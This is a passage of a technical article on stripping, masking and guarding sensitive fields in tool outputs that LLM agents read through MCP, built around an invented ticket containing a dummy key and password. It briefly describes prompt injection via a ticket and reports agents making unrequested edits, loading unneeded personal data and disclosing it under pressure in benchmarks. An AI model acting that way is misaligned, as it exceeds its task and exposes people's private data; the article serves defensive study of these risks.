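# Field stripping, pattern masking and write guards for sensitive data in LLM agent tool outputs

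## Tool outputs, records and the ways sensitive data gets out

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task one action at a time. The model picks an action, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next action until the task is complete. Most useful actions are calls to tools, which are other software such as a ticket system, a customer database or a log search. Whatever a tool returns is its tool output, which may consist of records, free text, error messages or counts. But the systems the agent works with also hold passwords, e-mail addresses and private notes that the agent doesn't need for its task.

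Three controls limit how much sensitive data reaches the model and what the model can change. Field stripping removes a named field and its value from a record that the agent may otherwise read. Pattern masking searches the remaining text for strings of a known form, such as API keys (long codes that one program uses to identify itself to another), and replaces them. A write guard prevents the agent from setting specified fields. All three run in a program between the agent and the tool.

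### How a tool output reaches the model

A language model's context is the text it takes as input when it produces its next step. It holds the instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier steps and the tool outputs so far. The model can't access the ticket system directly. It writes a tool call, which is the name of a tool plus some arguments (say, a "get ticket" tool and a ticket number). The application around the model sends the call and adds the result to the context as text.

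Many applications carry these calls over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that began at Anthropic. It now belongs to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, as TechTarget reported in *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. In *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's programming libraries. The protocol is clearly in wide use, though this figure comes from a supporter and counts downloads rather than deployments.

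The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes a host, which is the AI application; a server, which is the program that offers the tools; and a client, which is the part of the host that talks to one server. A typical exchange goes as follows:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema for the arguments.
2. The model chooses a tool, and the client sends the tool's name and the arguments to the server.
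3. The server runs the tool and returns a result.
4. The host adds the result to the conversation, where the model reads it.

The last step in the overview's sample code appends the content of the tool result to the conversation without checking it first. Since the July 2026 revision, each request is sent on its own, without a protocol session (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a program between the client and server can find the tool's name and arguments in one message.

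Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool result can contain structured data, free text or both. A tool that returns structured data should also return the same data as text for older clients, so a sensitive field can appear twice in one result. Clients should also pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its call, which means sensitive data can enter the context through errors too. A server may publish a schema describing a tool's output, but most tools don't have one. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers, of which 234 had a schema. The specification requires servers to sanitise tool outputs but doesn't define what that involves. A general definition would be hard to write because which data is sensitive depends on the organisation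 and the task.

### A ticket with more in it than the task needs

A small invented case makes this concrete. A record is one stored item, and a field is one named part of it. Ticket OPS-214 is a record with seven fields:

```json
{
  "key": "OPS-214",
  "summary": "Nightly billing export fails",
  "status": "open",
  "priority": "high",
  "reporter_email": "dana@example.com",
  "internal_notes": "Customer may cancel. Legal is reviewing the contract.",
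  "description": "The nightly export has failed since Monday. I tested it with this API key: sk_test_DUMMYKEY0000DUMMYKEY0000. If the server refuses the key, log in as admin, the password is still maple teapot."
}
```

The agent must summarise the ticket and set its status. It reads the record, writes a summary, and proposes this update:

```json
{ "status": "in_progress", "priority": "low" }
```

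Nobody asked for the priority change. The model may have treated the admin login as a workaround that made the issue less urgent. The update is still well formed, and the ticket system will accept it if the agent's account has permission to edit tickets.

Before returning the record, the ticket system checks whether the agent's credential (the token or password that proves who is calling) gives access to OPS-214. It does, so the system returns all seven fields. A summary of the problem doesn't need the reporter's address or the legal department's business. The description is harder to filter because the agent must summarise its opening sentence, but the rest contains a key and a password. Withholding the whole record would protect both secrets but leave the agent with nothing to summarise.

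The credential also usually gives access to far more than one ticket. Millstone and colleagues describe an agent that must summarise the issues of one engineering project using a service credential that can read many projects. The ticket system treats a read from any of them as valid, though the task needs only one. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, likewise observe that MCP tools often hold more authority than they need. An agent can load the full text of every ticket it can access into its context, whereas a person with the same access opens a few and chooses what to copy elsewhere.

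Record controls limit that breadth by setting rules on which calls may go ahead and which records may come back. They can restrict the agent to one project's tickets. But they do not filter the contents of a record, so OPS-214, which the agent has good reason to read, still arrives with the key, the password and the internal notes.

### Three events that people call leakage

The word leakage covers three different events here, and a control that stops one of them may do nothing about the others.

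A sensitive value can enter the model's context, which in the example happens as soon as the read call returns, before the model starts its summary. A value can also appear in the agent's answer or in a message it sends, as it would if the summary mentioned which API key the reporter had used. Finally, a write can do harm in the system where the record is stored, either by making data visible to more people (the agent copies the internal notes into a comment that the customer can read) or by changing something that must stay as it is, like the priority of OPS-214. Changing a priority doesn't leak anything, but it has the same cause as the other problems, which is that the agent has more access than its task requires.

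Millstone and colleagues use this division in their tests. They record a trace failure if protected data entered the context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change took effect. They check for all three in the run's logs rather than using another model to evaluate the run.

Sensitive data in an LLM agent's context can leak even if the final answer doesn't reveal it. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in LLM agents, that filtering the final answer was enough for a chatbot with no tools because the answer was the only way out. An agent also puts text into search queries and the arguments of later tool calls, sends messages to other agents, and may write notes to a memory that a different user's session later reads. If the model runs on another company's computers, as it often does, the data has already left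 the organisation by the time the model sees it, and that company may log or cache it.

Data can leak in these ways without an attacker. Suppose the agent working on OPS-214 decides to check whether the export still fails. It has just read a working key and an admin password in a description that makes trying them seem like a natural next step. Errico and colleagues call this type of agent an inadvertent adversary. Its calls are well formed and it follows its policies, but in pursuing the task it chains together steps that expose data, for instance by revealing a secret while debugging. It is hard to catch by looking for malice because each step looks sensible on its own.

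In prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into text that the agent will read, and the model may follow them as though they came from the user. Errico and colleagues describe a support ticket that asks for all the logs in the company's data warehouses to be zipped and uploaded to an outside address.

### How often MCP servers expose private data

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the largest count so far in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*. They collected 10,655 MCP servers from GitHub and seven public registries and analysed the source code without running it. Their method, taint analysis, marks where sensitive data enters a program and where data can get out, then searches the code for a path from one to the other. The entry points were secrets written directly into the code, files that typically hold credentials, and variables whose names suggest a secret or personal data.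 The exits were log and print statements, outgoing web requests and the values that tools return. A filter discarded false matches, such as a variable that counts the tokens a model has used.

| Finding | Servers | Share of all 10,655 |
|---|---|---|
| Contain private data | 6,657 | 62.5% |
| Have at least one leak under the study's rules | 1,317 | 12.4% |
| Write a credential to a log or the screen in plain text | 1,110 | 10.4% |
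| Write personal data to a log or the screen in plain text | 628 | 5.9% |
| Pass a sensitive variable to a web request or tool output | 43 | 0.4% |
| Pass a sensitive file's content to a web request or tool output | 10 | 0.1% |

The last four rows can overlap because one server can break several rules. Their percentages are calculated from the study's counts. Credentials made up 56% of the private items that Yan and colleagues found, and contact details another 30%.

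Most of the 12.4% is careless logging, which exposes secrets to people and programs with access to the logs but not necessarily to a language model. At most 53 servers, about one in 200, pass sensitive data to a web request or a tool output. Even that count overstates the leaks, because one of the published examples is a server that loads the key for a search service and puts it in the header of its requests, which is the normal way to use such a key.

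Yan and colleagues checked 200 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 192. They also report observing no missed leaks, but a sample of flagged servers cannot show how many the tool missed among the rest.

A more important limitation here is that the study looks for faults in server code, and a server that returns OPS-214 in full is working as its developer intended. The key sits in a variable with a name like "description", which no rule about suspicious names would flag. The one in 200 is therefore not a good estimate of how often agents receive sensitive data they don't need. The study does not measure that rate, which is probably much higher, since any correctly working tool that reads from an untidy ticket system will return such data.

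### Where a control can stand

There are four obvious places to intervene, and they differ in which of the three events they can still affect.

| Place | Value enters context | Value appears in answer or message | Harmful write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | Stops it for data outside the credential's reach | Only by withholding the data | Stops it where the credential lacks the right |
| Tool boundary | Can remove single fields and strings | Only by keeping the value out of context, or by blocking a message sent through a tool | Can remove single fields or refuse the write |
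| Prompt | Too late once the tool has returned | Asks the model to hold back | Asks the model to hold back |
| Reviewer of the final text | Too late | Can block or rewrite the answer | Too late |

A reviewer is a second model or a filter that checks the agent's answer before the user sees it. It could catch the API key in a summary of OPS-214. But by then the key has been in context for the whole run, and the new priority is already in the ticket system.

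Rules in the prompt come earlier and take almost no effort to add. The developer writes that the agent must not repeat credentials or alter priorities. But the same model that may misread the task must also enforce the rules. Such rules may well help, but the model can fail to follow them. In the test by Millstone and colleagues, agents with six explicit data-handling rules in the prompt still produced a trace failure in 57.6% of trials.

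The data source is in one respect the best place to withhold sensitive data, because data that never leaves the source can't leak from any later step. Some databases can restrict access by column as well as by row, and OAuth, the common standard for access tokens, lets an organisation issue a token with limited rights. If every system could issue a credential limited to the fields one task needs, much of the problem would disappear. But the source usually has information only about the account, not the task, and the account serves other tasks that need the other fields. Even perfect column permissions would not help with the description of OPS-214, because the secret and the useful sentence are in the same field.

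The remaining option is the tool boundary, a trusted program between agent and tool that every call and response must pass through. It receives the full record before the model does and the proposed update before the ticket system does, so it can act on a single field in either direction. Unlike the data source, it can apply different rules to different agents that share one credential. Millstone and colleagues argue for placing controls here and built a prototype. They work at Redpanda Data, which has a production system of the same design, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about timing holds regardless of who makes it.

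If the agent can reach the ticket system by another path, the boundary does not protect data on that path. The boundary also needs a connector schema for each tool, which lists the tool's operations and fields and marks how sensitive each field is. The rules do not cover any field missing from the schema. The boundary cannot edit the agent's final prose, and it cannot reliably recognise a secret in an ordinary sentence, such as the password in OPS-214.

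## Field stripping: removing protected fields from permitted records

If a field-stripping rule covers `internal_notes`, the model receives ticket OPS-214 without that field or its value. Record filtering instead keeps or drops whole records. In a table with a row for each ticket and a column for each field, filtering would remove rows and stripping would remove columns.

To write a stripping rule, someone must know which fields this kind of agent can do without. Those fields change less often than the tickets that belong to the agent's task, which a filter's writer must know and which can change with every assignment. One stripping rule can therefore cover thousands of tickets that nobody has looked at.

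### How the boundary decides what to keep

The boundary needs two documents to strip a record. One is the connector schema, which not only labels the fields but also defines field groups, or named lists of fields. The other is the policy, which states which agent may perform which operation and which field group it may receive. In the prototype by Millstone and colleagues, a read goes through four steps:

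1. The connector translates the agent's call into an operation on a type of record, such as "get" on "issue".
2. The boundary looks for policy rules that match the agent, the operation and the record type. If no rule permits the call, it stops here.
3. The ticket system returns the complete record to the boundary.
4. The boundary keeps the fields in the permitted group, discards the others and passes the result to the agent.

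A simplified connector schema for the example ticket might look like this:

```yaml
record: issue
fields:
  key:            low
  summary:        low
  status:         low
  priority:       low
  description:    low
  reporter_email: personal
  internal_notes: restricted
field_groups:
  triage: [key, summary, status, priority, description]
```

A policy rule then lets the agent read issues with the group `triage`, and OPS-214 changes as follows:

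| Field | From the ticket system | To the agent |
|---|---|---|
| `key` | OPS-214 | OPS-214 |
| `summary` | Nightly billing export fails | Nightly billing export fails |
| `status` | open | open |
| `priority` | high | high |
| `reporter_email` | dana@example.com | (no field) |
| `internal_notes` | Customer may cancel. Legal is reviewing the contract. | (no field) |
| `description` | Full text, with the API key and the password | Full text, with the API key and the password |

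The agent can still write its summary, and it no longer receives the reporter's address or the legal department's business. The key and the password still reach the agent because they are in `description`, which it needs. The label "low" on that field is therefore wrong for this ticket, although it may be right for most others.

Several rules can apply to one call. The party responsible for the data may permit a group F<sub>S</sub>, while the developer of the agent sets a narrower group F<sub>A</sub>. The prototype returns only the fields in both groups:

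F = F<sub>S</sub> ∩ F<sub>A</sub>

If the data owner permits everything except `internal_notes` and the developer permits `triage`, the agent receives the five `triage` fields. The developer can remove fields this way but can't restore one that the owner withheld. However, adding a permission to give the agent more fields can leave it with fewer. If somebody wants the agent to have the reporter's email address as well and adds a second permission with a group containing only `reporter_email`, the agent receives almost nothing, because the two groups have no field in common. This mistake is safe because it only removes fields, but the result will confuse whoever made it.

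Millstone and colleagues also connect the labels to a rating of the agent's vulnerability. Agent A has vulnerability v(A), and ℓ(f) is the highest vulnerability at which an agent may receive field f. The field passes only if v(A) ≤ ℓ(f). An agent that reads e-mail from strangers is more exposed to prompt injection than one that reads only internal tickets, so it would have a higher v and receive fewer fields. The prototype uses a single five-level scale.

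### Allowlists, blocklists and new fields

A field group is an allowlist, because the boundary removes every field the group doesn't list. A blocklist names the fields to remove and lets the rest through. For OPS-214 as it stands, a blocklist of `reporter_email` and `internal_notes` would produce the same result as `triage`.

Blocklists and allowlists behave differently when the tool changes. Suppose the vendor adds a field called `customer_phone`. With a blocklist, the phone number reaches the model on the day of the update, and nobody receives an error. With an allowlist, the field stays out until somebody adds it. If the vendor renames `internal_notes` to `private_notes`, the blocklist no longer matches the field and lets the notes through, while the allowlist still excludes them.

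*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes a system that applies the same default to data going the other way, from an agent's actions to an authorisation service and a permanent log. The system drops any field that nobody has classified and has no setting to change this. Oswal chose this because forgetting to classify a field then stops a policy from matching, which an operator can see and fix, instead of disclosing the field.

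That reasoning also applies to tool outputs, except that a missing field may be harder to notice, because a language model can often write a plausible answer without it. If the vendor adds a `due_date` and nobody updates the group, the agent will keep ranking tickets without considering deadlines. An allowlist therefore needs somebody to review new fields, or the agent's work will slowly get worse. I still think this is a much better failure than a leak, because most organisations can fix a poor ranking more easily than they can take back a phone number that has been exposed.

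However, an allowlist filters fields by name, not by content. If the ticket system starts copying the sender's address into the `summary` of tickets that arrive by e-mail, the address gets through because `summary` is a permitted field.

### When a stripped value is really absent

The case for field stripping is a short argument:

- The protected value occurs only in the named field.
- The connector schema contains that field and labels it correctly, so that the policy excludes it.
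- Every response passes through the tool boundary, and the boundary applies the rule to the whole response.
- Therefore the value is absent from this response.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and it doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. But Millstone and colleagues claim only that the removed value is absent from one execution. The same agent may obtain the value through another call, or work out a reporter's address from a visible name. Each premise can also fail in an ordinary ticket system.

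#### Copies elsewhere in the record

Stripping a field doesn't remove text that people have copied from it into other fields. For example, a support worker may paste "Legal is reviewing the contract" from `internal_notes` into the description to explain a delay.

Many ticket systems also copy data into a change history, which stores the old and new value of every edited field. If `history` is in the permitted group and somebody has edited the internal notes, the agent receives both versions of the notes. Removing the whole history would prevent this, but an agent may need it to report when the status changed. A more precise rule removes only the entries for stripped fields, which requires the connector schema to describe the structure of an entry.

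A test that Oswal uses would catch many such copies. It converts the complete output to text and searches for the identifying values under any name, because checking only that `internal_notes` is missing would overlook a value that has moved. For field stripping, a developer could put a distinctive string in each protected field of a test ticket, edit the ticket once to create a history, and search everything the agent receives for those strings. This would find copies that the software makes, but not text that a support worker pastes in later. The boundary could also search each live response for the value it has just removed. That would catch long exact copies but miss paraphrases, and it would produce many false matches for a short value such as "yes".

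#### Nested and custom fields

Each field in the example ticket holds one piece of text, but real records often contain nested objects. A `reporter` field may contain a name, an address and a phone number, and a group that permits `reporter` permits all three. To permit only some of these, the schema must refer to individual parts, such as `reporter.name`. It must also be able to refer to parts of the items in lists, such as comments and attachments.

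Organisations also add custom fields, which the vendor's documentation can't list. Some tools return these fields as one collection whose entries vary between customers. If the allowlist permits the whole collection, every new entry gets through, so the allowlist blocks nothing where staff are most likely to add something unexpected. Millstone and colleagues say that such a collection needs a finite list of permitted entries or must remain opaque to the policy. The cautious choice for an opaque collection is to strip it entirely.

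The benchmark doesn't show how well field stripping works in practice, because its mock ticket systems contained no rich text, no objects nested to arbitrary depth and no fields whose structure varies. On these systems, adding field stripping to record controls raised the share of trials without a trace failure from 46.7% to 69.4%.

A complete schema can also contain wrong labels. Software can detect a policy that refers to a nonexistent field group, but not a salary field that somebody mislabelled "low". Two copies of the labels can also become inconsistent. Oswal reports that this happened in his own system, where a Python library duplicated the table of field classifications. When the copies differ, each program follows its own table, so neither reports an error. His remedy is to generate the tables from one declaration. Millstone and colleagues recommend named owners for each schema and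 a review whenever the meaning of a field changes.

#### Two copies of one MCP result

MCP adds another copy, the text version that accompanies a structured result. The protocol has supported structured tool output since its June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Libraries can add the text copy without the server's developer choosing to include it. For example, a test in rmcp, a Rust library, checks that a structured result is also returned as serialised text.

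A boundary that strips `internal_notes` from the structured copy but forwards the text copy leaves the field in the copy that most clients show the model, according to the documentation of a Datalayer server. The boundary should strip the structured data first, then replace the server's text with a new copy generated from the stripped data.

The text copies are unlikely to disappear soon. A Model Context Protocol proposal on schemas would allow structured results to be lists or single values, although earlier clients may expect an object. Servers that return these forms would have to include the text as well. Stripping code would also have to handle a list of tickets with no object around it.

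Most servers may not produce a structured copy. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of the source code of 22 popular servers, found 18 that return only text. Eight of them return JSON as text, which a boundary can parse, strip and write out again. The other ten render the result as prose, Markdown or similar, and the survey describes their structure as discarded. The boundary would need a parser for each server's layout to strip fields from these results, and a small change in the layout could break that parser.

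### Tools that declare no output schema

The boundary must locate a field before removing it, but few tools describe what they return. The count of 1,856 tools that Millstone and colleagues cite comes from *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Shi and Fu's team searched GitHub for MCP projects, ranked the results by stars, screened them by hand and kept 100 servers. They connected a small client to each server and recorded each tool's description. Every tool had an input schema, but only 12.6% had an output schema.

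It is unclear how far this figure applies to less popular servers. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 41% of 2,766 randomly sampled tools had annotations, another optional part of a tool's description, against 59% in an earlier hand-picked sample. This suggests that selection makes MCP tools look better documented than they are. But the share was only 17.5% in the sample by Shi and colleagues, so their figure for output schemas could be too low or too high for MCP servers in general. They also excluded servers that generate their tools while running, which would be among the hardest to cover with a fixed list of fields.

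An output schema can state that `internal_notes` is text, but it has no standard place to record who may read it. Someone still has to add the sensitivity labels and field groups before it can serve as a connector schema.

Millstone and colleagues give two remedies for an existing server without an output schema. The server's developer can add one. If the organisation doesn't control the server, a program between the server and the agent can supply the schema, but somebody must then keep it in line with what the server returns. Their prototype avoids the problem because its connectors define both the schema and the mapping. They wrote these connectors by hand from the published interfaces of the ticket systems Jira and ServiceNow. Writing connectors by hand is probably the most dependable option for a few important tools, but it would be a lot of work for a hundred.

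An organisation could also derive a schema from sample responses, but a field that appears in one ticket in a thousand may be missing from the samples. This makes the method dangerous with a blocklist, which would let the missing field through. An allowlist would remove it, so an incomplete schema would make the output less useful but wouldn't expose the field. If nobody can describe a tool's output in any of these ways, the remaining choices are to refuse calls to the tool or to accept that the agent receives whatever it returns.

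### Older forms of the same control

Databases had this control long before language models did. An administrator can restrict an account's access by column, or define a view (a stored query that behaves like a table) and leave a salary column out of it. An application with access only to the view can't read the salaries through it, whatever query it runs.

Web APIs often did the opposite. The server returned the complete object, and the web page displayed only the parts the user was supposed to see. Anybody who inspected the traffic could read the rest. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security faults, called this excessive data exposure in 2019. Its 2023 list of API risks includes it under API3:2023, "Broken Object Property Level Authorization", which also covers letting users change properties they shouldn't. OWASP advises developers to select the properties they return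 instead of converting the whole object automatically.

This fault is worse with an agent. A web page that displayed only three of a record's seven fields at least hid the other four from ordinary users. A model receives all seven in its context, with no separate display step where a developer could leave some out.

#### Silent and announced removal

The two database methods differ in whether the user learns that data was withheld. In PostgreSQL, a query for all columns fails with an error if the account lacks permission to read even one of them. A view returns its result as though the hidden column didn't exist.

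Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004), in *Extending Query Rewriting Techniques for Fine-Grained Access Control*, showed that silently removing data from a query can mislead the user. Suppose a student may see only her own grades and asks a database for the average grade in a course. If the database quietly limits the query to the permitted rows, it returns her own average, which she may mistake for the class average. They called this approach the Truman model, after the film about a man who lives in an artificial world without knowing it. In their alternative, the database answers a query only if the permitted data are enough to answer it correctly, and otherwise rejects it.

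Their example concerns missing rows, but a missing field can mislead an agent too. If a manager asks whether anyone outside support is involved with OPS-214, an agent reading the stripped record may wrongly answer that nobody is, and it has no way to discover the error. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may mistake a filtered view for the complete one, but add that a warning may reveal that protected data exist. Their experiments didn't compare these two risks.

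How much a warning reveals depends on its form. If a marker appears only when a ticket has internal notes, the agent can learn which customers the company has written notes about, whereas a marker on every ticket reveals only that tickets can have such notes. A fixed sentence in the tool's description ("this tool returns selected fields; others may exist") reveals even less and doesn't depend on the record. It would give the agent a reason to answer "I can't see that" instead of "no". The production system at Redpanda Data, as Millstone and colleagues describe it, removes stripped fields from both the response and the tool's advertised schema. This stops the agent from asking for fields it can't have, but on its own it makes the removal harder for the agent to notice. Adding the fixed sentence seems the better default, though it is an open question whether models would heed it.

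### Leaving the choice of fields to the agent

All of this takes considerable work, and it may be unnecessary if a capable agent could either request only the fields it needs or receive every field without disclosing the protected ones. Two benchmarks are relevant to these possibilities.

In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested what data agents acquire when nobody is attacking them. Their 1,182 cases are everyday tasks over synthetic records in 16 domains, such as healthcare and finance. For each case, they decided in advance which data the task required and counted an exposure when a tool output contained a listed item the task did not require. The cases cover seven kinds of unnecessary data access, such as opening an unrelated file or loading years of data for a question about today.

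In 218 cases, the excess data consists of fields the task doesn't need. One task asks for two laboratory values, a patient's glucose and HbA1c. The agent can first list the available field names without seeing any values. It can then call the database tool with `fields="glucose, hba1c"`, which returns everything the task needs, or with `fields="*"`, which also returns the patient's national identity number and home address. In a published run, Claude Sonnet 4 used `fields="*"`. Its answer contained only the two laboratory values, so a reviewer reading only that answer would have found nothing wrong. When the researchers asked a follow-up question, the agent disclosed the identity number.

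Across all seven kinds of case, exposure ranged from 6.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues also gave five of the ten agents a system prompt that listed protected categories of data and told the agent never to expose them without authorisation.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Exposure | Exposure with the privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.3% | 10.6% | 6.9% |
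| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 36.5% |

The completion rates are from the runs without the privacy prompt. The prompt reduced exposure for every agent, but by less than half. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to acquire more unnecessary data (the rank correlation across the ten agents was 0.82), although GPT-5.1 was an exception.

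These rates don't measure the choice of fields alone, because Zhang and colleagues publish no separate figure for the 218 cases. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may choose more carefully. But the advantage of stripping doesn't depend on the exact rate. If the boundary permits only the laboratory values, an agent that requests `*` receives nothing else from the patient's record. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that a workflow's owner and a privacy reviewer should set its scope in advance.

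Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026), in *DUMA-Bench*, tested the other possibility, in which the agent has the protected data and must withhold it. Four of their 35 tasks concern a support agent with access to customer files that mix shareable and restricted information, such as a guarantor's name, passport, birthdate and phone number. In one task, the agent receives what appears to be a regulator's demand for the "full package". In another, an operator describes a protected field as harmless, and a third task adds claims of supervisor approval and legal threats. The fourth has no user, and the agent must keep personal data out of the note it writes when closing a ticket.

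The tests covered 14 models, with and without an active user played by GPT-4o-mini. On the customer-record tasks, the agents broke the rules in 5.6% of runs without a user and 24.9% with one. A model judged whether each answer disclosed protected data. Reviewers manually checked 60 of these judgements, drawn from three groups of tasks, and agreed with 56.

The exact rates deserve some caution because they come from only four tasks, and it isn't clear how many runs they cover. The 1,960 runs in each setting are what 14 models would produce with five repeats of 28 tasks, not four. A smaller comparison of nine models, none from the GPT-5 family, gave a failure rate of about 12% with an active user. Even there, agents passed all five repeats of a customer-record task only 74% of the time, so an agent that withholds a passport number in one conversation may give it to a more insistent caller in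 another.

Aleksandrov and colleagues counted what the agents disclosed, so a run in which the agent read the passport number but didn't disclose it counts as a success in their benchmark. Under the definition of a trace failure, that run would have failed when the number entered the context. If the boundary strips the passport field from every response, a user can't pressure the agent into disclosing the number, because the agent doesn't have it.

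Field stripping works only for data the agent never needs. A support agent may have to compare a caller's birthdate with the one on file, or send a message to an address it has no reason to read. Stripping those fields would prevent both tasks.

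## Replacing a value instead of removing its field

Stripping `reporter_email` from OPS-214 doesn't affect an agent that only summarises the ticket. But an agent that answers tickets may need to know whether the reporter left an address, and one that looks for duplicates must match reporters across tickets. The model doesn't need to read the address for either task, or to send the reporter a message, so the tool boundary can keep the field and replace its value. This is field masking, and how much it reveals depends on the replacement.

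### Five replacements and what they reveal

A full mask replaces every value with the same text, such as `[hidden]`. The agent learns only that the field has a value, and not even that if the boundary also masks empty fields. Stripping and full masking are the only two operations after which Millstone and colleagues claim that a value is absent from the response. A mask may not fit the field's type, as when a tool's schema describes `salary` as a number and `[hidden]` is therefore invalid. The production system at Redpanda Data changes the type it advertises for a masked field.

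A partial mask leaves part of the value visible, such as the last four digits of a card number, so that a support agent can confirm which card a customer means. Those digits can be enough to identify someone. If the digits are random, about 95% of the people in a file of 500 customers have a combination nobody else in the file shares. Partial masks are also hard to combine. If the data owner's policy shows the last four digits and the developer's shows the first six, neither is stricter. The prototype by Millstone and colleagues applies overlapping masks in a fixed order, which makes the result repeatable but doesn't guarantee that it reveals less.

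A stable typed placeholder, such as `[EMAIL_1]`, gives the value's type and a number, and the boundary uses the same placeholder each time the value appears. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a service that sends these placeholders to a language model and restores the real values afterwards if the model's output needs them. Restoring a value can fail if the model alters its placeholder. The program in *LLM-Redactor* (2026) restores only exact matches, so it would leave "Email 1" unchanged. Models can also invent placeholders that correspond to no value. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) counts these separately when testing whether placeholders remain intact in a model's output.

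The boundary can instead insert a made-up value of the same format, for example `kira@example.net` for `dana@example.com`. Software that checks for a valid address will accept it. The replacement reveals any features of the original format it keeps, which may include the length or a prefix. People may also mistake it for the real value, so someone reading the agent's answer may write to an address that doesn't exist or, worse, belongs to a stranger.

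A reference ID is a meaningless token that only a trusted component can turn back into the value. A placeholder with a stored mapping can also be turned back into the value, but a reference ID needn't reveal the value's type. The trusted component can also store conditions with the ID, such as which agent may use it and where the value may go.

| Replacement | Example for `dana@example.com` | Reveals type | Reveals length | Reveals that two records share a value |
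|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mask | `[hidden]` | No | No | No |
| Partial mask | `d***@example.com` | Usually | Only if the mask keeps it | Partly, since different visible parts rule out a match |
| Stable typed placeholder | `[EMAIL_1]` | Yes | No | Yes, while the mapping lasts |
| Made-up value | `kira@example.net` | Yes | If the format keeps it | If the boundary reuses it |
| Reference ID | `ref_8f3kq2` | No | No | If the boundary reuses it |

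All five replacements reveal that a value exists unless the boundary also fills empty fields. The type column describes only the replacement itself. In OPS-214, the field's name already reveals the type.

### Two replacements in OPS-214

Suppose the agent must find other tickets from the same reporter and then ask that person for a log file. Typed placeholders are enough for the search:

```json
[
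  { "key": "OPS-214", "reporter_email": "[EMAIL_1]" },
  { "key": "OPS-198", "reporter_email": "[EMAIL_1]" },
  { "key": "OPS-203", "reporter_email": "[EMAIL_2]" }
]
```

The agent can tell that OPS-214 and OPS-198 have the same reporter. For this to work, the boundary needs a rule that treats spelling variants such as `Dana@Example.com` and `dana@example.com` as one address.

For the message, the boundary can return a reference ID in `reporter_email`, which the agent copies into its next call:

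```json
{ "to": "ref_8f3kq2", "text": "Could you send us Monday's export log?" }
```

The boundary checks that this agent may email this person, replaces the ID with the address and forwards the call. If the mail tool returns "Message sent to dana@example.com", the boundary must mask that output too, or the model will receive the address.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes the same method for copying customer contacts from a spreadsheet into Salesforce, a system for managing customer records. The MCP client replaces names, addresses and phone numbers with tokens before the model sees them, then looks up the real values when the agent passes the tokens to the next tool.

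A reference ID could also solve the birthdate problem. The agent would pass the caller's answer and the ID to a comparison tool, which would return only yes or no. The tool would have to limit the number of attempts, because a century contains only about 36,500 dates.

### When masking makes an agent worse

These methods work because the agent doesn't have to reason about the value. If it does, masking can make the task fail. According to Salesforce's *Explore LLM Data Masking*, the company's software masks personal data in many of its prompts, but not for its Agentforce agents. *LLM Data Masking*, also from Salesforce, explains that masking slowed the agents down and interfered with their planning, and that many customers reported less accurate answers. For instance, an agent that must list accounts similar to a given one needs the details of that account. Salesforce gives no measurements.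 One of the protections it offers instead is a set of agreements that model providers won't retain the data, but the data still enters the context.

*Redakto* (2026) tests a redaction program on ordinary texts and reports that, in most cases, they stayed about as useful as before. This is consistent with Salesforce's experience, because a summary can still make sense with `[PERSON_1]` in it, but a database lookup for `[PERSON_1]` returns nothing unless some component restores the name first.

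### SlotGuard: placeholders that keep their structure

Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, tried to keep what the agent needs while hiding the rest. Their system runs on the user's computer, between the agent program and the company that hosts the model. It treats the computer and its tools as trusted and tries to keep private data from the model's host. It works as follows:

1. Rules search each tool output for file paths, e-mail addresses, host names and credentials. A small local model can suggest further items, such as a revealing filename. SlotGuard accepts a suggestion only if the exact text occurs in the output and its type is one that the task allows.
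2. SlotGuard replaces identifying details with typed placeholders but leaves useful structure around them. The path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`, so the model still receives a path to a PDF in a legal folder.
3. It replaces each credential with a random made-up value of the same format. A label such as `API_KEY` could lead the model to conclude that the key is missing, or to write a command that no longer parses.
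4. A graph for the session links each protected value with its other appearances, such as a key inside a web address or a later mention by keyword.
5. When the model calls a tool, SlotGuard checks that each placeholder exists, has the right type and stays within the permitted folders. Only then does it restore the real values for the tool.

The placeholders need identifiers that stay the same within a session. For a value v of type τ(v), SlotGuard computes

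u(v) = HMAC<sub>k</sub>(τ(v) ‖ v)

where k is a secret key for the session and ‖ joins the two texts. HMAC is a keyed hash, which always turns the same text and key into the same code. With an ordinary hash, anyone could compute the codes of likely addresses and look for a match, but here they would need k. A new key for each session also prevents someone from matching the codes between sessions, although the visible parts of a path can still connect them.

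#### The cost to task success

Xia and Park ran 200 synthetic tasks on four models. They compared the original text with two redacted versions. One used generic redaction, which replaces values with opaque labels, and the other used typed placeholders based on the public rules of VibeGuard, an open-source redaction tool.

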